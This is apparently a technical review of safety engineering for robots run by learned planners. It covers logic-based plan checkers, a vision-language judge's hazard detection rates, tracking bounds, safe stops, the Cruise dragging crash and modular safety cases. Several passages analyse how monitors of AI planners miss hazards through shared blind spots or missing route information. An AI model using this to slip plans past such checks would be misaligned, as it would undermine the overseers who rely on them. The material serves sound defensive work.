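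A newer version has the same limitation. kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini Robotics 2.5* reports Google's claim that the share of tasks completed safely near people rose by 43%, but does not give the starting share. On Google's new test of disguised harmful requests, ER 2 resisted 82% of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon, a model used in training the new version, resisted 99.5%.

### Turning safety rules into logic

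A check outside the planner can enforce some rules about meaning if the interface carries the right information. *GARV* (Das, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such check, RoboGuard, developed by Ravichandran and colleagues, combines safety rules with a semantic graph, a map that labels places and objects and records how they connect. A language model turns these into site-specific rules in temporal logic, which describes what may happen over time.

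Suppose the general rule is to stay out of hazardous areas, and the map contains a construction area C. The site rule is then

G ¬goto(C)

G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not", so the robot must never go to C. A rule for the microwave could take the same form:

G ¬place(spoon, microwave)

Before the robot moves, a small program checks the planner's list of actions and rejects the plan if any action breaks a rule. In tests by Das and colleagues, this check took about half a millisecond. The learned model is involved only in writing the rules, and an engineer can read each rule to see whether it is right.

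However, the program can only check the events it receives. Das and colleagues paired RoboGuard with SPINE, a planner that uses semantic maps. RoboGuard produced the correct rule about the construction area on all four test maps, but it still accepted two plans that would take the robot through that area. One plan said only to go to the laboratory, and the other said to go there and map it. Neither plan mentioned the construction area, but the shortest route to the laboratory ran through it.

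### Two routes to the hall

Das and colleagues propose GARV as a remedy, which expands each action before checking it. For example, a robot in a storeroom, S, might receive the command "go to the hall". It can reach the hall, H, through a corridor, K, or through the construction area, C. Both routes have two steps, and the rule is again G ¬goto(C).

| What the program checks | Events | Result |
|---|---|---|
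| The plan as written | goto(H) | Accepted |
| The route through the corridor | goto(K), goto(H) | Accepted |
| The route through the construction area | goto(C), goto(H) | Rejected at C |

Checking the plan as written misses the problem. Checking the route that the navigation software has selected is better, but a safe route through the corridor today doesn't make the command safe if the software could send the robot through the construction area tomorrow.

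GARV therefore requires an action contract, which lists every route and side effect that an action may produce. For "inspect the sensor", the contract would include driving to the sensor if the robot's software does that automatically. A plan π passes only if

for every τ in Tr(π), τ satisfies φ

where Tr(π) is the set of all event sequences that the contracts allow for the plan, and φ is the safety rule. The software tracks the robot's location, whether it has broken the rule, and which action it is carrying out. With four places, two rule states and one action, which is either in progress or finished, there are at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations to examine.

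In the hall example, GARV finds the step from S to C and returns it as a counterexample. If the navigation software accepts instructions about the route, GARV can then select the corridor. Otherwise the command remains uncertified, because there is no way to ensure that the robot takes the safe route.

The action contract also has to change when the navigation software does. In one test case, every shortest route was safe, but allowing one extra step made an unsafe route possible. An update that lets the robot detour around a blocked door could therefore invalidate the certificate, even if the planner, map and rule stay the same.

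Das and colleagues first tried the method on 28 hand-written cases. It exposed all 12 hidden hazards, still accepted all 14 safe plans, and rejected the two openly unsafe plans. The researchers had planted the hazards, so the results show that the method works as designed but not how often such hazards occur.

The 14 cases with SPINE and RoboGuard included the two hidden hazards. In the other 12, RoboGuard blocked two unsafe plans without help, passed five safe plans, and produced no verdict on five. Those five failed because SPINE sent each "inspect" command with an object and a question, while the checker expected a single value. A written interface contract specifying the format would have prevented this. All the experiments used fixed maps on a computer, with no physical robot.

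A simpler method is enough for some rules. On 30 larger maps, each tested with three limits on route length, GARV found a safe route in 72 of 90 tests and none in the other 18. Deleting the forbidden area from the map and searching for a path gave the same answer every time. So for a permanently closed area, an integrator can give the controller a keep-out zone, which turns the semantic hazard into an ordinary limit on position. GARV is more useful when the rule depends on what happened earlier, such as allowing the robot into C only after it has passed a checkpoint, because deleting C would also rule out the permitted route.

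### When the check has the same blind spots

The main objection to these methods is that the check relies on a learned model or a map that may contain the same mistakes as the planner. If the construction area is missing from the map, GARV will certify a route through it. Das and colleagues acknowledge that a missing connection, an outdated map or an undocumented side effect can invalidate a certificate.

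A correct map at the start of a task may not be enough either. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) argues that logic-based guardrails catch explicit hazards but struggle when the instruction is harmless and the danger develops during the task. Blocking the next action may also leave the danger in place. If a robot has put a pan on a hot stove, stopping could be worse than finishing the task and turning the stove off.

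Chen and colleagues measured what one learned check missed. They placed a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, between the VLA and the simulated robot. The model assessed the instruction and image at the start of each task and again about every 20 steps, and could replace the VLA's action with a command to hold still.

| Type of hazard | Unsafe tasks detected | Safe tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
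| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Harm to people | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |

The judge's detection rate in simulation averaged 77%, but it was zero for harm to property. Without refusal training, π0 threw away valuables in 41 of 100 trials on the real arm. The judge would have stopped none of these if it performed as it did in simulation. Giving the judge only the text of the instruction raised detection across all tasks from 83.3% to 91.6%, but also raised false alarms from 13.8% to 25.0%.

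A check may still help even if it shares much of the planner's knowledge, because a planner's actions don't always reflect that knowledge. The judge detected every electrical hazard, while VLAs built on similar models went ahead despite them. Chen and colleagues suggest that training a model to produce actions may suppress or bypass its knowledge of safety. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why a second model can catch errors even if it has no more knowledge than the planner.

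Some failures also have nothing to do with recognition. In the two plans that RoboGuard wrongly accepted, the map showed the construction area and the rule prohibited it, but the checker didn't receive the route. An action contract fixed this, which a better vision model would not have done.

The check can also use information from a source other than the robot's cameras, such as a site manager who marks closed areas on the map each morning. This source doesn't share the planner's errors. GARV also leaves a plan unresolved if it contains a movement with unknown effects, unless the contract covers the possibilities conservatively. This handles recognised gaps, but it can't correct a map that shows something false as certain.

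These replies are more convincing for places than for objects. A building has few enough rooms that a person can keep their labels up to date. A robot that tidies a storeroom will keep encountering objects nobody has listed, so the check has to recognise them from images. A learned judge can reduce the number of dangerous commands that reach the controller, but the safety case shouldn't rely on it alone to prevent serious injury. If staff accidentally gave the robot one instruction a week that could injure someone, a judge that detected 93% of these instructions would miss three or four a year. For known dangers such as blades, a locked cabinet that the robot can't open would be more reliable.

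## What the controller must report back: feasibility, tracking error and safe stops

Command limits, monitors and semantic checks deal with what the planner sends to the controller, but the planner also depends on information from the controller. If a humanoid has drifted 20 centimetres off its path, or a safety filter has stopped its arm halfway to a shelf, a planner without this information will choose its next action for a position the robot isn't in.

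### Tracking error and the size of obstacles

The tracking error is the distance between the robot's planned and actual positions. In the storeroom example, the controller's maker supplied a limit of 0.10 metres on this error. *FaSTrack* (Herbert, Chen and colleagues, 2017) shows how to calculate such a limit before the robot moves.

The method uses two models. The planning model is very simple, for example a point that moves at up to a set speed and can change direction instantly. The tracking model describes the real machine, including its acceleration limits and disturbances such as wind up to a stated strength. The software then treats the two models as opponents in a pursuit game, where the planned point and the wind move to widen the gap between point and machine, and the machine moves to keep it small. A limit on the gap that holds in this worst case holds for every path the planning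 model allows, even though real planners don't aim to widen the gap.

If r is the state of the machine relative to the planned point, and l(r) is the distance between them, the game has the value

V(r) = sup (planner, disturbance) inf (control) max over time of l(r)

The smallest value of V is the tracking error bound. The calculation also produces a safety controller, stored as a look-up table. The machine must use this controller when the error reaches the bound, but can use any other controller at other times.

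For a robot on a straight line, the bound has a simple form. Let the planned point move at up to w, let disturbances change the robot's speed by up to δ, let a be the robot's greatest acceleration or braking, and write W = w + δ. In the worst case, the planned point runs one way until the robot matches its speed, then reverses along with the disturbance. The robot needs 2W/a seconds to match the new speed, and the distance between them changes by 2W²/a in that time. At best, the robot trails by half that distance beforehand and overshoots by the other half, so

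bound = W²/a

| Condition | Tracking error bound |
|---|---|
| Planned speed up to 0.5 m/s, disturbance up to 0.1 m/s, a = 1.6 m/s² | 0.23 m |
| A heavier load or worn brakes cut a to 1.2 m/s² | 0.30 m |
| Wheel slip raises the disturbance to 0.2 m/s | 0.31 m |
| The planner raises its top speed to 1 m/s | 0.76 m |

In the first case, the planner enlarges every obstacle by 0.23 metres and then plans as though the robot followed its path exactly. If the brakes wear, the look-up table still contains 0.23 metres, and the robot could hit a shelf that the plan cleared by 0.25 metres. An unmodelled load or a stronger disturbance has the same effect.

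The controller can compare the measured error with the bound, but by the time the error exceeds the bound, the robot may already be touching the shelf. It is better to measure the causes of the error. The controller could weigh each load and record the braking at every routine stop, then send the planner a new bound when either changes. A longer version of the work, *FaSTrack* (2021), leaves sensing errors and updates to the bound during operation to future research.

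Herbert and colleagues' main example is a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables. It follows a planned point that moves at up to 0.5 metres per second in each direction, in wind of up to 0.1 metres per second. The bound on tracking error is 0.81 metres in each direction, so the planner can't use a gap narrower than 1.62 metres. The quadrotor must also detect obstacles from at least 1.67 metres away, which is twice the bound plus one planning step. Its simulated sensor reached 2 metres. After each step, the software resets the planned point to the quadrotor's actual position.

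Herbert and colleagues list neural networks among the planners that could use this method, but their demonstration used a conventional planner that checks each path against the enlarged obstacles. A VLA's camera images show the shelf at its ordinary size, so an integrator would need a separate program to check the VLA's path against the enlarged shelf and keep its planned speed within w. The 2017 guarantee also assumes obstacles stay still, so it doesn't cover people.

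### Whether the controller can follow a particular plan

A tracking error bound must cover the hardest path to track that the planning model allows, so it is too cautious for most paths. The controller can often report something more useful about a specific plan. *Contract-based hierarchical control using predictive feasibility value functions* (Berkel, Wabersich and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this without revealing how the controller works, which is useful because car makers often combine planners and controllers from different companies.

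Their controller uses model predictive control. At each step, it calculates a series of inputs for the next few seconds, applies the first one, and repeats. Normally each limit has the form c(x) ≤ 0, where x is the predicted state. For example, c could be the robot's distance from its path minus the permitted 0.30 metres. The controller adds a slack variable ξ to each limit on the state:

c(x) ≤ ξ, with ξ ≥ 0

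The slack shows how far the robot would exceed the limit. The controller's physical inputs, such as steering angle, have no slack because a motor can't exceed its own range. The feasibility value of a plan is then the smallest total slack that any permitted series of inputs can achieve:

h\* = min Σ ξ

The controller can follow the plan within all its limits if h\* is zero, but not if h\* is positive. The planner penalizes each plan in proportion to h\*, so it tends to avoid plans that the controller can't follow. The planner needs only the value of h\*, so the controller's maker can keep the model and limits secret.

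Calculating h\* for every candidate plan would take too long while the robot is moving. Berkel and colleagues therefore propose that the controller's maker approximate it beforehand, using a look-up table or a neural network trained on sample plans. They tested the look-up table in a driving simulation. The planner treated the car as a point moving at constant speed in a fixed direction, while the controller used a more realistic model with tyre forces. One plan for passing an obstacle had a positive value, and the simulated car strayed too far from it. Another had a value of zero, and the car stayed within its limits. These two plans illustrate the idea but provide almost no evidence about how often the table is wrong.

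Even the exact value leaves out information that matters for safety. Exceeding a limit by 1 centimetre at each of 50 steps gives the same total as exceeding it once by 0.5 metres, but the small violations may be harmless while the large one could be a collision. A safety report should therefore also include the largest violation of each limit and when it would happen.

### When a neural network supplies the feasibility value

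Berkel and colleagues prove that if h\* is exactly zero at the start, the controller can satisfy its limits for the whole task, provided the machine behaves as its model predicts. A neural network only approximates h\*. If its output is always within ε of the true value, an output of zero shows that h\* is at most ε, which isn't enough for the proof.

The maker can restore the guarantee by training the network on stricter limits. For example, if the robot may stray 0.30 metres from its path and ε is 0.05 metres, the maker trains the network with a limit of 0.25 metres. If the output is then zero, the controller can keep the robot from exceeding the stricter limit by more than 0.05 metres, and so within 0.30 metres of its path. Other limits need margins too.

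This works only if ε holds for every state and plan, and tests on sample plans can't show that. The planner makes the problem worse because it searches for plans with low values, and so tends to find those that the network has wrongly approved. Suppose the network approves one infeasible plan in a thousand. If the planner considers 100 infeasible plans and the errors are independent, there is nearly a 10% chance that at least one gets through. A retrained planner might also propose plans unlike any in the network's training data.

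It is safer to use the network only to narrow down the candidates. The controller then solves the exact problem for the one plan the planner chose, before the robot moves. If it finds inputs with zero slack, those inputs prove that the plan is feasible under the controller's model. If the search fails although a solution exists, the only consequence is that the controller rejects a feasible plan. The safety case then doesn't have to rely on the network's accuracy.

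### When the robot does something other than what the planner commanded

A feasible plan can still change during execution. Suppose a VLA sends a chunk of ten forward movements of 2 centimetres each, followed by a command to open the gripper over a shelf. When someone reaches across, a safety filter halves the last eight movements. The hand stops 8 centimetres short, but the gripper still opens on schedule and the watering can falls on the floor. The filter kept every movement safe, but opening the gripper was safe only at the planned position.

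A new camera image would show the planner where the hand is but not why it stopped there. The planner might send the same movement again, and the filter would block it again. Movements altered by the filter can also take the arm into positions missing from the training data, as in the drawer experiments by Huang and colleagues. *VLPSA* (2026), which describes a filter for the robot's whole body, reports better collision avoidance in all cases but lower success on some tasks.

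One remedy is to give the planner a record of its last command and the movement that followed. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) tests this by slightly changing the size of the robot's movements while a program selects actions for a VLA. With the record, the program succeeded in 55.67% of episodes and had 16.6% fewer safety violations than a VLA choosing its own actions. But this comparison includes the benefit of the selection program. When the researchers hid only the record, the difference in safety cost was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The experiment also changed movements only mildly, so it provides little evidence about filters that stop the arm completely.

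Another remedy is to restrict what the filter may change. The filter in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) keeps the robot on the planner's path to avoid such unfamiliar positions. If such a filter changes only the robot's speed along the path, the controller can report progress as a single number, and the gripper can stay closed until the robot reaches the end. But the robot can't steer around an obstacle, so it has to wait for the obstacle to move or for the planner to send a new path.

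If the controller refuses a command outright, it should report the reason. The planner can then ask a person for help if the load is too heavy, or try another route if the path is blocked. If the planner receives only "failed", it has no basis for choosing between them.

### Stopping a robot that has to balance

Some filters have a fallback for when they can't find a safe action. The one in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) triggers an emergency stop. On an arm bolted to a table, this can mean cutting the power, which engineers call Stop Category 0. In Stop Category 1, the motors keep their power until the machine has come to a controlled stop.

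A walking humanoid falls if it loses power. Carole Franklin, standards director at the American trade association A3, said the same of four-legged and other balancing robots, according to ZDNet Korea, and an ISO group is writing a safety standard for such machines. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes an industrial installation that avoids Category 0 stops so that the robot doesn't fall. The humanoid keeps power while it stops, which resembles Category 1, but the researchers don't claim that classification. They would first have to verify what happens inside the robot during a stop, which is outside the scope of their safety evaluation.

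A simple model shows why a humanoid also needs space to stop. It treats the body as a pendulum balanced on one foot. To come to rest, the robot must put its foot ahead of its centre of mass by a distance of

x = v √(z/g)

where v is its speed, z is the height of its centre of mass and g is gravity. With z at 0.9 metres, a robot walking at 0.5 metres per second needs a foothold about 15 centimetres ahead. At 1 metre per second, it needs one 30 centimetres ahead. If there is a box on that piece of floor, the robot can't stop this way, even if its motors and software work perfectly.

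*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) calls the states from which a humanoid can stop reliably its safe-stoppable envelope. These states are similar to the recoverable states in a Simplex design. The researchers train a neural network to recognise them, so its output is an estimate that needs its own evidence.

The planner can help by choosing routes with room for the next step and by not sending the humanoid over a threshold with a load it can't hold while stopping. The controller therefore has to report to the planner how much time and space the robot needs to stop, and update these figures as the robot's speed and load change. It should also report how a stop ended, because a humanoid standing under power can still fall, while one sitting on the floor can safely switch off.

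### San Francisco, October 2023

A wheeled vehicle doesn't fall over when it stops, but it can still make the wrong kind of stop. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The following account comes mainly from a report by the engineering consultancy Exponent that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published with some passages blacked out.

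The Cruise car hit the woman at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. Its software then used data from laser sensors to work out where the impact had occurred. Just before the collision, those sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed toward the next lane. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

The car should have made an emergency stop after a frontal impact of this kind, whereas after a side impact it was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place. About 0.05 seconds after stopping, the car set off again to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

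A warning sign appeared 3.8 seconds after the impact, when one wheel began to spin because the woman's body was resisting the car's motion. At 5.8 seconds, the mismatch in wheel rotation put the car into a "degraded state", which triggered a stop, and the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software did not track them after the collision.

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the accident. As with Ariane 501, the equipment worked but the design didn't cover the situation. Cruise ranked the car's degraded states by how well it could still drive, so the software treated a wheel slipping after a collision as a driving problem, not as a possible sign of a person under the car. Stopping immediately at any unexpected resistance after a collision would probably have shortened the distance the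 car dragged her, but to avoid dragging her at all, it had to stay where it was.

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, argues that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where everyone is, including anyone underneath. In the Cruise crash, remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends waiting briefly for such help. He also criticises the industry's term for the goal of such manoeuvres, a "minimal risk condition", because it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, though the risk need not be minimal.

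Pulling over had a purpose, since a stopped car can block traffic and emergency vehicles. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) suggests that Cruise may have programmed its cars to pull over immediately after public criticism of them for blocking lanes, though the published investigation doesn't give a reason. Even so, waiting a minute would usually do little harm compared with the risk of driving over someone.

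Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles because of this defect. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is once every 500,000 to 5 million hours. If each of the 950 recalled vehicles drove ten hours a day, the fleet would reach 500,000 hours in under two months. Cruise updated the software and said that a car with the new version would have stayed still in the October collision. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025, and its *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had by then ceased operations.

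An arm that has trapped someone's hand against a table may have to release the pressure instead of staying still. The interface contract should therefore specify how the robot responds to each kind of contact, and what it does if it can't tell which kind has occurred.

### Status messages and their deadlines

For the storeroom humanoid, the contract could require the following reports. Each command needs its own number so that the planner can match each report to its command.

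| Report from the controller | Deadline | If the report is late or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Command accepted, or refused with the limit it would break | Before the robot starts to move | The robot doesn't start |
| Commanded movement and actual movement, with the reason for any difference | Before the next action that depends on position, such as opening the gripper | The robot discards the rest of the chunk |
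| Current tracking error and current bound | Before the error can grow from the warning level to the bound | The monitor starts a safe stop |
| Time and space needed to stop | Before the robot enters a space too small for the stop | The robot doesn't enter |
| Stop started, and later the final posture and whether power is still on | One control cycle after each event | The planner treats the robot as still moving |
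| Unexpected contact or resistance | Before any movement except a release that the contract allows | The robot stays still, balances and calls a person |

The integrator can calculate the tracking deadline. The humanoid's error bound is 0.10 metres. If the controller sends a warning when the error reaches 0.05 metres, and the robot is stuck while the plan moves on at 0.5 metres per second, the error reaches the bound 0.1 seconds after the warning is sent. The warning has to arrive and something has to act on it within that time.

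A planner that receives one image a second can't meet that deadline. The warning should therefore go first to the monitor between the two layers, which can pause the plan and start a safe stop. The planner should receive a copy for its next decision. The monitor must also detect when messages stop arriving. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a humanoid installation in which a watchdog timer brings the robot to a standstill if communication fails. The robot must be able to complete this stop without further messages from the planner.

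## Dividing claims and responsibility in the safety case

A safety case for a whole robot contains many claims, and each needs someone responsible for showing that it is true. Among them are claims that the robot meets each deadline in its interface contract. In the storeroom example, a tracking warning must lead to action within 0.1 seconds. The controller's maker can measure how long its software takes to send the warning, and the monitor's supplier can measure how long the monitor takes to respond. Neither knows how busy the network between them will be, so the integrator has to measure the network delay and add up the three times.

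### Joining the suppliers' arguments

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), defined in the Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021). A goal is a box that contains a claim, such as "the robot stops before it touches a person". Lines connect it to narrower claims that support it, and the lowest claims connect to evidence such as test reports. Other symbols record the context in which a claim holds and the assumptions behind it.

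Modular GSN divides the safety argument into modules, for example one for each supplier. In a single diagram, each supplier would have to show its whole argument to the others. The Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) explains that each module can have an interface that lists the public claims, context and assumptions other modules may use. The rest of the module can stay hidden to protect the supplier's intellectual property.

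When a module depends on a claim that its author can't support, the author marks the claim "to be supported by contract". In GSN, a contract is a small separate argument that connects this open claim to public claims in other modules. It must also show that the public claims hold in a context consistent with the open claim's.

Suppose the integrator of a warehouse robot needs the claim "the robot brakes from 1.2 metres per second within 0.45 metres, with loads up to 100 kilograms". The robot maker's public claim gives the same speed and distance, but only for loads up to 60 kilograms. Whoever writes the contract has to compare the loads, a difference that a hurried reader could easily miss, and will find that the maker's claim doesn't support the integrator's. The integrator must then limit the load to 60 kilograms or ask for more braking tests.

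Two modules of a safety case may support claims in each other, but the standard doesn't allow circular arguments. The integrator therefore has to remove the circular dependence between the planner's claims and the controller's before joining their modules, for example by basing the controller's tracking claim on the program that enforces the command limits.

When part of an argument is hidden, the integrator can see the public claim but cannot judge the evidence for it. An independent assessor could read the hidden part under a confidentiality agreement. Software support is also uneven. gsn2x, a tool for drawing safety-case diagrams, does not support module interfaces or contracts between modules, according to the *Standard support* section of its documentation. A small integrator can keep the same information in a table.

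### Two devices from the car industry

Car makers have bought safety-related parts from other companies for decades, and ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, provides two ways to divide the work. One is the safety element out of context, a part that a supplier develops before it knows which car will use it. The supplier writes down the safety requirements and operating conditions it assumes, develops the part to meet them, and delivers the list with the part. The car maker must then check every assumption against the real car. If one is false, somebody has to change the car or the part, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

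Most robot controllers are in a similar position, since their makers don't know which planner or workplace the controller will be used with. The maker might assume that loads stay below 60 kilograms and that a separate device detects people. These assumptions are the controller's half of the interface contract. Ariane 5's inertial reference unit shows what can happen without the confirmation step. It came with assumptions from Ariane 4, and nobody compared them with the new trajectory.

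The other device is the development interface agreement, in which customer and supplier assign the safety activities. It names the responsible people on each side and lists the documents they will exchange. For a learned planner and a controller, it could specify who tests the planner with the safety filter switched on, who investigates refused commands, and how much notice the planner's developer gives before changing the model. An integrator that uses a planner over the internet on standard terms may be unable to negotiate any of this, and then has to do the work itself. Legal liability depends on rules outside the agreement.

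### Guidance for learned components and autonomous systems

Neither device deals with the special problems of a component whose behaviour comes from training data. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, University of York, 2021) addresses these in six stages, which cover the scope of the argument, the requirements, the data, training, verification and deployment. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency-braking system, the full process produces 34 items of evidence.

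Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, work through an example in which a learned model detects stop signs. From the needs of the whole car, they derive three requirements for the detector:

- It must detect a stop sign correctly in 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- The chance of reporting a sign that isn't there must be below 1% in each frame.
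- The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

They then translate these into a minimum score of 0.90 on mean average precision, a common measure for object detectors, and require the model to reach it in rain, fog, glare and other conditions.

The limits make sense only together with the software that receives the detections. At 30 frames a second, a false-detection rate just under 1% could produce about 1,000 false stop signs an hour. The decision software therefore has to wait for several detections before it brakes. This filters out random errors, but not an advertising board that looks like a stop sign in every frame.

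AMLAS also starts from requirements already assigned to the learned component. Paterson and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in the argument, so an integrator can't rely on AMLAS to find a requirement that everyone overlooked at the interface. They focus mainly on conventional models trained in advance on labelled data, which they distinguish from generative models such as large language models. An integrator could still use the AMLAS stages as a checklist for a language-based planner, but would need another way to define a correct answer to an open-ended instruction.

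The requirements come from a companion process for the whole system, *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026). Engineers first specify how the complete robot must behave, then break this specification down into requirements for subsystems and components. At each level, they must justify that the new requirements keep the intent of those at the level above. Engineers can use AMLAS once a requirement applies to a learned component.

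In one SACE example, a robot meets an object on its path. The analysis covers whether the object is there, whether the robot's software has registered it, and whether the robot continues, slows down, changes course or stops. The robot may hit the object because it failed to detect it, or because it detected it and drove on anyway. Stopping is also a possible hazard, since the robot might obstruct a route. Hawkins and colleagues define the hazard by the situation and the decision, and treat the robot's wrong belief about the object as a possible cause. This is useful when several companies share the work, because one hazard can lead to separate requirements for the perception system, planner and monitor.

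SACE also covers bought-in components that can't meet the requirements an engineer gave them. The engineer changes the design, for instance by adding another component, and redistributes the requirements. An integrator could do this with a planner whose developer rules out safety-critical use, by adding a monitor and moving the planner's safety requirements to it. SACE covers only work before deployment. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, so the integrator has to get that definition elsewhere.

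### Certificates that components exchange at run time

A conventional safety case describes one combination of parts, but a robot may lose a sensor or connect to new equipment during a shift. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp, at Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering, developed conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), which allow for such changes. Before deployment, engineers write several guarantees for each component and the conditions each one depends on. A condition can be a guarantee from another component or something the robot checks itself. While the robot runs, a simple program selects the strongest guarantee whose conditions hold.

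Take the warehouse robot from the stopping-distance example, with a person walking toward it at 1.6 metres per second. At speed v, it needs a clear distance of

d = vτ + v² / (2a) + d_margin + 1.6(τ + v/a)

where the last term is how far the person walks before the robot has stopped. With the earlier values (τ = 0.25 seconds, a = 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres), a certificate could contain these options:

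| Conditions at run time | Guaranteed safe speed |
|---|---|
| Scanner guarantees detection at 2.55 m; load at most 60 kg | 1.2 m/s |
| Scanner guarantees detection at 1.5 m; load at most 60 kg | 0.62 m/s |
| No valid guarantee from the scanner, or load unknown | 0 |

SACE contains a similar idea, the "reduced operating domain". In its example, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors continues at low speed to a safe place.

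The planner doesn't have to take part in the exchange. If the monitor enforces the speed limit, its certificate can supply that guarantee. Engineers still have to foresee the useful combinations, and the scheme depends on the guarantees being true. For example, a scanner with a dirty window that still reports a range of 2.55 metres would make the program select the wrong speed.

### Three ways to allocate safety duties

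An integrator can assign all safety functions to the controller and monitor and leave the planner unrated, so the safety case doesn't rely on it. The robot maker has to prove the braking distance and the limits on motion. The monitor's supplier has to prove that the monitor detects dangerous states in time. The integrator must show that these functions together prevent every listed hazard, whatever the planner commands. The planner's developer doesn't have to prove anything about safety, which makes the planner easier to replace.

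This works well for collisions, but not when the controller can't distinguish a safe command from a dangerous one, as with the metal spoon and the cup. For such hazards the integrator has to change the workplace or forbid the task, and each ban makes a general-purpose robot less useful.

Alternatively, the controller and monitor can be responsible for safe motion and the planner for semantic hazards. The planner's developer then has to show how reliably it recognises and handles dangerous tasks, given the objects and instructions that occur at the site. The integrator has to show that no hazard is left uncovered by both layers. In one case, a filter shortened an arm's movement, and the gripper opened 8 centimetres short of its target and dropped a watering can. Both suppliers could have denied responsibility, because the original plan was sound and every filtered movement was safe.

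The evidence for a planner in this role is still much too weak for serious hazards. In the earlier example, one dangerous instruction a week comes to 0.026 an hour if the robot works 2,000 hours a year. To keep missed instructions below one per million hours, the rate for performance level d, the planner could miss only one in 26,000. The best detection rates in the tests described earlier came from small sets of examples and can't support such a figure. Shared duties are more credible when the remaining hazards would cause only minor harm, such as a broken plate.

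In the most demanding arrangement, the planner performs a safety function, for example by being the only thing that stops the robot near people. The whole chain from camera to brakes then needs a performance level. The developer has to prove how often the model misses a person, how long it takes in the worst case, and what happens when the computer fails. The safety case for SMIRK is a partial precedent, but detecting pedestrians is a single task with a measurable right answer. For autonomy in general, *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) describes gaps between the assurance available for AI-based systems and that for conventional safety-critical ones, and suggests that a combination of new methods may partly reduce them.

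Some humanoids may need this arrangement anyway. If a neural network such as Figure's System 0 keeps the robot upright during a protective stop, the network is part of the safety function, even if a conventional scanner triggers the stop. The integrator can leave the network unrated only if a separate controller can bring the robot to a safe posture.

### Splitting a requirement between two parts

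Leaving the planner unrated is an extreme case of splitting an integrity requirement, which sets how dependable a safety function must be. ISO 26262 grades these requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. It allows engineers to split a D requirement between two elements that each meet B, or between one that meets D and one with no safety grade. Each element must be able to satisfy the original safety requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. The split relaxes the demands on how engineers develop each element, but the limit on random hardware failures for the whole function stays the same.

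These grades apply to cars, but the reason for requiring independence applies equally to robots:

P(both fail) = P(planner fails) × P(monitor fails | planner fails)

The vertical bar means "given that". If one blocked camera causes both the planner and the monitor to fail, the second factor is close to 1 and the monitor adds almost no protection. The integrator therefore needs evidence of how the monitor performs when the planner fails, not just how it performs on average.

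Shared parts are easier to find than shared errors in design or training. An engineer can check a wiring diagram to see whether two computers share a power supply, but two models from different companies may have learned the same mistake from similar data. An integrator who can't rule this out should assign the full safety requirement to a different kind of monitor, such as a laser scanner, and claim no risk reduction from the planner.

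### A chain of three probabilistic guarantees

In the May 2026 position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues propose a different division for agents controlled by a language model, such as a care robot that visits residents' rooms. A user layer checks the plan against the instruction and the rules, and would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. An operational layer checks whether the robot may act in the current conditions, and blocks a room where a clinical procedure is taking place. A functional layer enforces limits on motion and force, and stops the robot when a resident steps into the corridor. Each layer's guarantee becomes the next layer's assumption.

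If U, O and F stand for the three guarantees, the chain rule of probability gives

P(all hold) = P(U) × P(O | U) × P(F | U and O)

If each factor is 0.99, the product is 0.99³, or about 0.970. At least one guarantee then fails in about 3% of plans, or three times a day for a robot that carries out 100 plans a day. Not every failure hurts someone, but the calculation helps set a failure budget. If the integrator can accept one failure in a million plans, the failure rates of the three layers must add up to about one in a million. A user layer that fails once in 1,000 plans exceeds this a thousandfold, however good the others are.

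The second and third factors are conditional, so the integrator has to measure them on plans that passed the earlier layers. Suppose the integrator instead measures each guarantee separately on all plans and finds that each holds in 99% of them. All three then hold in 97% of plans if the failures never coincide, and in 99% if the failures share one cause and always coincide. Multiplying the separate rates gives 97.03%, which is correct only in special cases, such as when the failures are independent.

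Bensalem and colleagues note that when failures tend to occur together, assuming independence makes the result too pessimistic. This is true for a chain in which every layer must work. For a monitor that backs up a planner, the same assumption is dangerously optimistic, because the monitor is most likely to fail when the planner does.

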